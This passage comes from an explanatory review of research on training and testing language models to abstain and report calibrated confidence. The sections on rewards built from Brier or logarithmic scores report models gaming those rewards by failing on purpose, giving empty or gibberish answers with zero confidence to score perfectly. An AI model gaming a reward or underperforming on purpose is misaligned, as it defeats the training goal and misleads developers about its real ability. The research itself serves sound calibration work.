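In the study by Kumaran and others, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions when the threshold was only 10%. Unless its chance of being right was below 10% on nearly half the questions, it abstained far too often. I-CALM's result may seem to conflict with Moon's. In Moon's study, the threshold was also the reward for abstaining, and raising it had almost no effect. He suggests that models respond mainly to whether abstaining earns any reward, and much less to the size of the reward.

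These experiments most likely mean that models treat a stated penalty partly as a hint that they may abstain. That can still improve their scores, as it did for GPT-5 and Grok 4. But a developer who sees abstention rise after stating a penalty can't assume that the model will choose correctly when to answer at a different penalty. Besides the abstention rate, Moon recommends reporting which questions a model answers and how its decisions change with the threshold.

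### What a stated penalty leaves out

People who ask a chatbot for a birthday almost never specify a penalty for mistakes, such as three times the value of a right answer. Kalai and colleagues concede that tests with no stated penalty are closer to real use in this respect. A model could learn to follow confidence thresholds perfectly on benchmarks and still guess whenever the user doesn't mention one.

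If the scoring rule is unstated, a model can't adjust how readily it guesses to match the penalty for a wrong answer. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but this ranking fits any positive penalty. A model suited to a penalty of 1 would guess too often under a penalty of 9, and the reverse mismatch would make a model abstain too often. Stating the rule is therefore fairer when comparing models.

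Stating the penalty for a wrong answer doesn't settle how a model should behave when no penalty is stated. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing an elevator's weight limit, and that overestimating such a limit is worse than making a small mistake while helping a student study. A good assistant would recognize the difference without being told. They suggest testing this with unstated penalties that suit each question, though someone would have to decide how harmful each error is. Such a test would complement tests with stated penalties, since a model needs both to choose a sensible confidence threshold for answering and to act on it.

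Another objection is that the scheme sorts responses only into right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. It gives no special credit for "sometime in autumn", or for "30 September, but I'm only 60% sure", which can be more useful than a bare date or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues chose the three categories for simplicity and would like graders to handle hedged answers too. Ravikumar proposes reporting calibration error and the Brier score alongside the three categories. These measures would give a model credit for stating its confidence honestly even when its answer is wrong.

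## Training language models to report their own uncertainty

Developers can build a scoring rule into a model's training as well as its tests, using *reinforcement learning*. The model writes several responses to the same question, and a program gives each response a number, its *reward*. Training then makes responses with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable. To teach reasoning, developers usually give 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. This encourages guessing, because a wrong answer gets the same reward as admitting ignorance. It also doesn't encourage the model to state its confidence truthfully, because the reward doesn't depend on the stated confidence.

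One way to train a language model to report its uncertainty is to have it state a confidence with each answer and reward it with a strictly proper score. This works for weather forecasters, who can't change the weather. But a language model chooses the answer its confidence refers to, so it can guarantee a perfect forecast by deliberately answering wrongly and stating zero confidence.

### Why a deliberate error can earn the most

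Suppose a model's best answer to a question about a birthday has probability p of being right, and the reward is the negative Brier score, which is at most 0. If the model states a confidence of p, its expected reward is −p(1 − p), which is −0.24 when p is 0.6. If it instead gives an impossible date, such as "31 February", with a confidence of 0, its reward is always 0.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They had already trained a model to answer questions, and they continued its training with the Brier score as the only reward. The model ended up giving empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. It got no questions right, and its Brier score and calibration error were both zero.

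Their repair is to add 1 to the reward for a right answer. An honest model can then expect

p − p(1 − p) = p²

Averaging over thresholds for abstaining gives this same reward, apart from its scale and a constant. Because p² increases with p, the model does best by giving its most likely answer. A date with a probability of 0.6 has an average reward of 0.36, one with a probability of 0.3 has an average reward of 0.09, and an impossible date such as 31 February has a reward of 0.

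The same repair fails with the logarithmic score. At p = 0.5, an honest answer has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193, which is worse than the 0 earned by a deliberate error with a confidence of 0. The table gives the expected reward for an honest answer under four rules, all of which give that deliberate error a reward of 0.

| Probability that the best answer is right | Brier score alone | 1 if right, plus Brier score | 1 if right, plus twice the Brier score | 1 if right, plus logarithmic score |
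|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.6 | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Damani and colleagues prove that the repair works if the bonus for a right answer is large enough that a right answer scores at least as well as a wrong one at every stated confidence. At a stated confidence of q, the Brier penalty for a right answer exceeds the penalty for a wrong one by (1 − q)² − q², or 1 − 2q. This is never more than 1, so a bonus of 1 is enough. Under the logarithmic score, the difference is ln((1 − q)/q), which is 4.6 at a confidence of 0.01 and grows without limit as the confidence approaches 0, so no fixed bonus is enough.

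*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends this result to rewards in which the bonus may depend on the stated confidence. The paper shows that, under a proper rule, the model never gains by failing on purpose if a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at confidences close to 0. The Brier score with a bonus of 1 only just meets this condition, because both answers earn 0 at a confidence of 0. If the Brier score counts double, with the bonus still at 1, a right answer at that confidence earns −1, and the model does better to fail deliberately whenever its best answer has less than a 50% chance of being right. With the logarithmic score and a bonus of 1, the threshold is about 65%.

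A developer who prefers the logarithmic score can give it less weight. Dividing the score by 5.3 limits the problem to confidences below 1/203, and the developer can then stop the model from stating confidences that low.

### Rewarding correctness and calibration together

Damani and colleagues tested the combined reward, 1 for a right answer plus the Brier score, on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs. These included both of the needed paragraphs for a third of the questions, only one for another third, and neither for the rest, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. For each question, the model wrote out its reasoning, gave an answer, discussed what might be wrong with it and stated a confidence from 0 to 1.

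For comparison, they trained another copy of the model with a reward for correctness only. They also trained a separate classifier, a full copy of the language model, to predict whether that copy's answers were right. The test questions came from HotpotQA and six other benchmarks that none of the models had trained on.

| Method | HotpotQA: share correct | HotpotQA: calibration error | Six other benchmarks: share correct | Six other benchmarks: calibration error |
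|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward and separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Combined reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained with the correctness reward stated near certainty almost every time, so its calibration error on HotpotQA equals its share of wrong answers. The combined reward nearly eliminated that error and barely changed the share of correct answers. Both models named the wrong person when asked who won an oceanography award in 2018, but the model trained with the correctness reward stated 100% confidence and the one trained with the combined reward stated 25%.

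Most of the improvement on HotpotQA came from lowering the model's overall confidence. Its Brier score fell from 0.37 to 0.21, but a model that got 62% of the questions right and always reported 62% confidence would score about 0.24. The model did learn to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones to some extent. If we pick one of each at random, the right answer has the higher confidence about 69% of the time, compared with 50% if its confidence carried no information.

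The reward mattered more for calibration than the written discussion of uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues told the model to leave out the discussion, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the model trained with the correctness reward to add such a discussion lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

They repeated the experiment with 15,000 mathematics problems. The combined reward lowered the calibration error on mathematics from 0.26 to 0.10 and left accuracy at about 73%. The separate classifier was equally well calibrated there and was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Two other small models trained on HotpotQA also became better calibrated without a noticeable loss of accuracy, although one of them, Qwen3-8B, still had a calibration error of 0.23.

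Another way to prevent deliberate errors is to apply the Brier reward only to the part of the response that discusses and states the confidence, so that training doesn't adjust the answer. When training started from the model with the correctness reward, this method kept the share of correct answers at 62% and gave a calibration error of 0.08. It was less effective than the combined reward, but it doesn't need a bonus.

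### Models that learned to give up

The theory shows when a deliberate error increases the reward, but a model has to discover this during training. Damani and colleagues found that it sometimes does. They designed a guessing game in which a model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one. It could also give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. When the reward combined a correctness bonus with the logarithmic score, the model nearly always chose the invalid answer and got nothing right. When the Brier score replaced the logarithmic score, it got 34% right. But when they used the logarithmic score on HotpotQA, the model got 59.5% right and showed no sign of failing on purpose.

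Tan and colleagues compared many more rewards, training a model with 3 billion parameters on each of four sets of questions. They also ran some of the comparisons on two other small models and got largely similar results. The table shows the share correct for some of their question sets. In "HotpotQA with gaps", they removed two paragraphs at random, so some questions lacked necessary facts.

| Questions | Correctness only | Correctness and Brier | Correctness and twice Brier | Correctness and logarithmic | Brier or logarithmic alone |
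|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 65.7% | 65.0% | 65.1% | 64.7% | 0% |
| HotpotQA with gaps, easy | 62.7% | 63.2% | 53.0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| HotpotQA with gaps, hard | 21.0% | 20.3% | 9.6% | 2.0% | 0% |
| BigMath, hard | 32.3% | 31.2% | 31.9% | 27.5% | 0% |
| DeepMath, easy | 53.1% | 51.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the reward was the Brier or logarithmic score alone, the model got almost nothing right on any dataset. Adding a correctness bonus to the ordinary Brier score prevented this on every dataset. The two rewards with too small a bonus had mixed effects. On HotpotQA with gaps, they reduced accuracy proportionally most on hard questions, as the theory predicts, because under these rewards a deliberate error earns a higher expected reward only when the best answer is unlikely to be right.

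Tan and colleagues explain how a model could exploit such a reward without giving up completely. Suppose it has a 40% chance of answering correctly, but would earn more by being right 20% of the time and reporting 20% confidence. It can try its best half the time, write gibberish the other half, and always report 20%. Its confidence is then perfectly calibrated because it has lowered its accuracy to match. A calibration test alone would not reveal this, and a developer who looked only at overall accuracy might miss it if the model was improving on easier questions.

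The incentive doesn't predict how often a model will give up. When the Brier score counted double, the model should have kept trying on questions where it had a better than even chance, yet on DeepMath it stopped getting even the easy ones right. On the hard BigMath questions it got about 32% right and should often have given up, but it hardly did. Tan and colleagues leave open what determines the outcome. Their final training responses included "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which their program counted as wrong, so giving up could look much like an honest admission of ignorance.

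A sound incentive didn't guarantee good results either. One of their rewards gives c for a right answer at confidence c and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. This rule comes from averaging over penalties for errors, and it never makes a deliberate error worthwhile. But the model trained with it got only 33% of the easy DeepMath questions right.

This rule also penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. At a true probability of 0.8, stating 0.9 lowers the expected reward by 0.039, while stating 0.7 lowers it by 0.019. The Brier score penalizes the two mistakes equally. Tan and colleagues generally found that rewards with lighter penalties for overconfidence produced more overconfident models. Training never reaches the honest report exactly, so the shape of the rule affects whether a model errs toward overconfidence or underconfidence.

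### Rewards for abstaining

A developer may only need a model to say "I don't know" at the right times, without stating a probability. The simplest approach is to set three reward values, for a right answer, an abstention and an error. TruthRL, a method from 2025, uses fixed values that make answering better than abstaining, in expected reward, when the model's probability of being right is above 0.5.

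Damani and colleagues tried a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. The model got the same share of HotpotQA questions right as with their combined reward, but its calibration error was 0.31 instead of 0.03. For this test, they told the model never to abstain and to state its confidence, so the result doesn't show how well it chose when to abstain. The result fits the theory that a reward with a single threshold, here 0.5, teaches a model only whether its chance of being correct is above or below that threshold. They add that a model that learns to abstain on hard questions may stop attempting them, and so never get better at them.

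*UCPO* adjusts the reward for expressing uncertainty during training, according to the model's progress and the difficulty of the question. It also separates uncertain responses from definite ones when comparing rewards, and reports gains in reliability from these two changes. But if the reward for abstaining changes from question to question, so does the confidence threshold for abstaining, and a user can no longer tell how confident the model is when it says "I don't know".

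Stating the threshold in the question would avoid this if the model learned to apply it. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, using Qwen3-14B and short factual questions from the TriviaQA benchmark. For a threshold t, the reward was 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. They trained the model with thresholds of 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9 and tested it at 0.65 and 0.85 on TriviaQA and a second benchmark, NQ-Open.

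They compared the trained models with two filters that applied the threshold outside the answering model. Both filters prompted the original model for its best short answer and showed that answer only if its estimated chance of being right exceeded the threshold. If the model abstained despite the prompt, that counted as an abstention. The simpler filter prompted the original model to say whether the answer was true and used 500 graded questions to convert its response into a probability. The other used a second copy of the model, the *selector*, trained on 8,000 graded answers. The table gives approximate numbers of right and wrong answers per 100 questions, averaged over both thresholds. The scores are average rewards, so always abstaining scores 0.

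| Method | TriviaQA: right | Wrong | Score | NQ-Open: right | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, with the threshold stated | 45 | 34 | −0.141 | 15 | 42 | −0.279 |
| Best of the trained models | 22 | 6 | 0.009 | 5 | 5 | −0.023 |
| Original model with the simple filter | 16 | 5 | 0.024 | 4 | 7 | −0.031 |
| Original model with the selector | 26 | 4 | 0.042 | 5 | 4 | −0.012 |

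Reinforcement learning removed about 28 wrong answers per 100 TriviaQA questions, but also 24 right ones. That is worthwhile for anyone who considers an error at least 0.85 times as bad as a right answer is good. The selector gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the trained model.

The trained models hardly responded to the threshold itself. When it rose from 0.65 to 0.85, the share of TriviaQA questions that the best model answered fell by only 2 percentage points. The share fell by about as much for a version whose reward always used a threshold of 0.75, regardless of the stated one. With the selector, it fell from about 41% to 21%.

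Part of the difficulty is that this kind of training depends only on how each response's reward differs from the rewards for other responses to the same question. A right answer always earns 1 more than a wrong one, whatever the threshold. If all eight responses are answers, raising the threshold therefore lowers every reward by the same amount, and the model learns nothing about when to abstain. If all eight are abstentions, every reward is 0, so the model has no incentive to start answering again. A model can therefore learn to apply a threshold only from questions that it sometimes answers and sometimes abstains on.

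These results don't rule out teaching abstention with reinforcement learning. Terven and colleagues used only 504 questions for it, compared with 2,000 for the selector, and their results varied a lot between runs. In an earlier experiment with a model of the same size, replacing the usual correctness reward with one that penalized errors raised the average score by 0.17 on TriviaQA and 0.31 on NQ-Open. Penalizing errors during training helps, even if it doesn't produce a model that can follow every threshold.

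### Confidence on new kinds of question

Damani and colleagues report an average calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar benchmarks, but the error varies widely between benchmarks. The table shows the results on each one for the model trained on HotpotQA with the combined reward. The last column gives the Brier score the model would have had if it had stated its accuracy on that benchmark as its confidence in every answer.

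| Benchmark | Share correct | Calibration error, correctness reward | Calibration error, combined reward | Brier score, combined reward | Brier score from always stating the share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12% | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 61% | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91% | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
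| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42% | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 45% | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

The model was too confident about obscure facts (SimpleQA) and not confident enough about everyday reasoning (CommonsenseQA). If nearly all its errors in confidence on each benchmark were in the same direction, its average confidence was about 46% on SimpleQA, where it got 12% of answers right, and 61% on CommonsenseQA, where it got 91% right. It had learned to be less confident in general, but it adjusted far too little to the difficulty of the subject. TriviaQA was the only benchmark where it clearly beat a forecaster who knew just the model's overall accuracy on that benchmark.

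The model trained with the correctness reward looks well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, but only because it reported high confidence everywhere and these questions were easy. The combined reward greatly improved calibration on most of the other benchmarks. It makes the model's stated confidence a much better guide, though the figures are not reliable enough to take literally on an unfamiliar subject.

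The model's credences were also less coherent on unfamiliar questions. Damani and colleagues collected several answers to the same question, only one of which could be right, and added up the average confidence the model gave each. The totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA but tended to exceed 1 on other benchmarks, so a bookmaker could have made a guaranteed profit by selling the model bets on all the answers.

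Checking answers from outside the model has the same weakness. Terven and colleagues adjusted the selector's probabilities on TriviaQA and applied the same adjustment to NQ-Open. At a threshold of 0.85, less than 15% of the answers the selector showed should have been wrong, but 34% were. None of the methods scored above zero on NQ-Open, so always abstaining would have been better.

The grading may be partly responsible. The program marked an answer wrong unless it matched a reference answer exactly, apart from minor differences in form. Terven and colleagues had 150 responses reviewed and found 40 that the program had wrongly marked as errors. They chose the sample for variety, so this isn't an estimate of the overall rate. With those labels corrected, the selector's score on NQ-Open rose to about −0.004, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Faulty grading also affects training.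 A model trained on such grades learns how likely the program is to accept its answer, which can be lower than the probability that the answer is right.

The evidence therefore doesn't show whether a model's own confidence is better or worse than an outside check. Terven and colleagues' selector did better than their trained models, but those models learned only whether to answer. Damani and colleagues trained a model to state probabilities, and on unfamiliar questions it was slightly better calibrated than their outside classifier. All these models are small, and larger ones may stay better calibrated on new subjects.

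The most sensible approach at present is probably to train a model to state its confidence, then use graded questions from each new subject to correct the numbers before applying a threshold. This can correct the general level of confidence, but it can't make the model better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. On GPQA, Damani and colleagues' model gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one only about 55% of the time. After correction, it would have to state a confidence close to 42% for nearly every answer, so a user would learn about as much from its overall accuracy on those questions.
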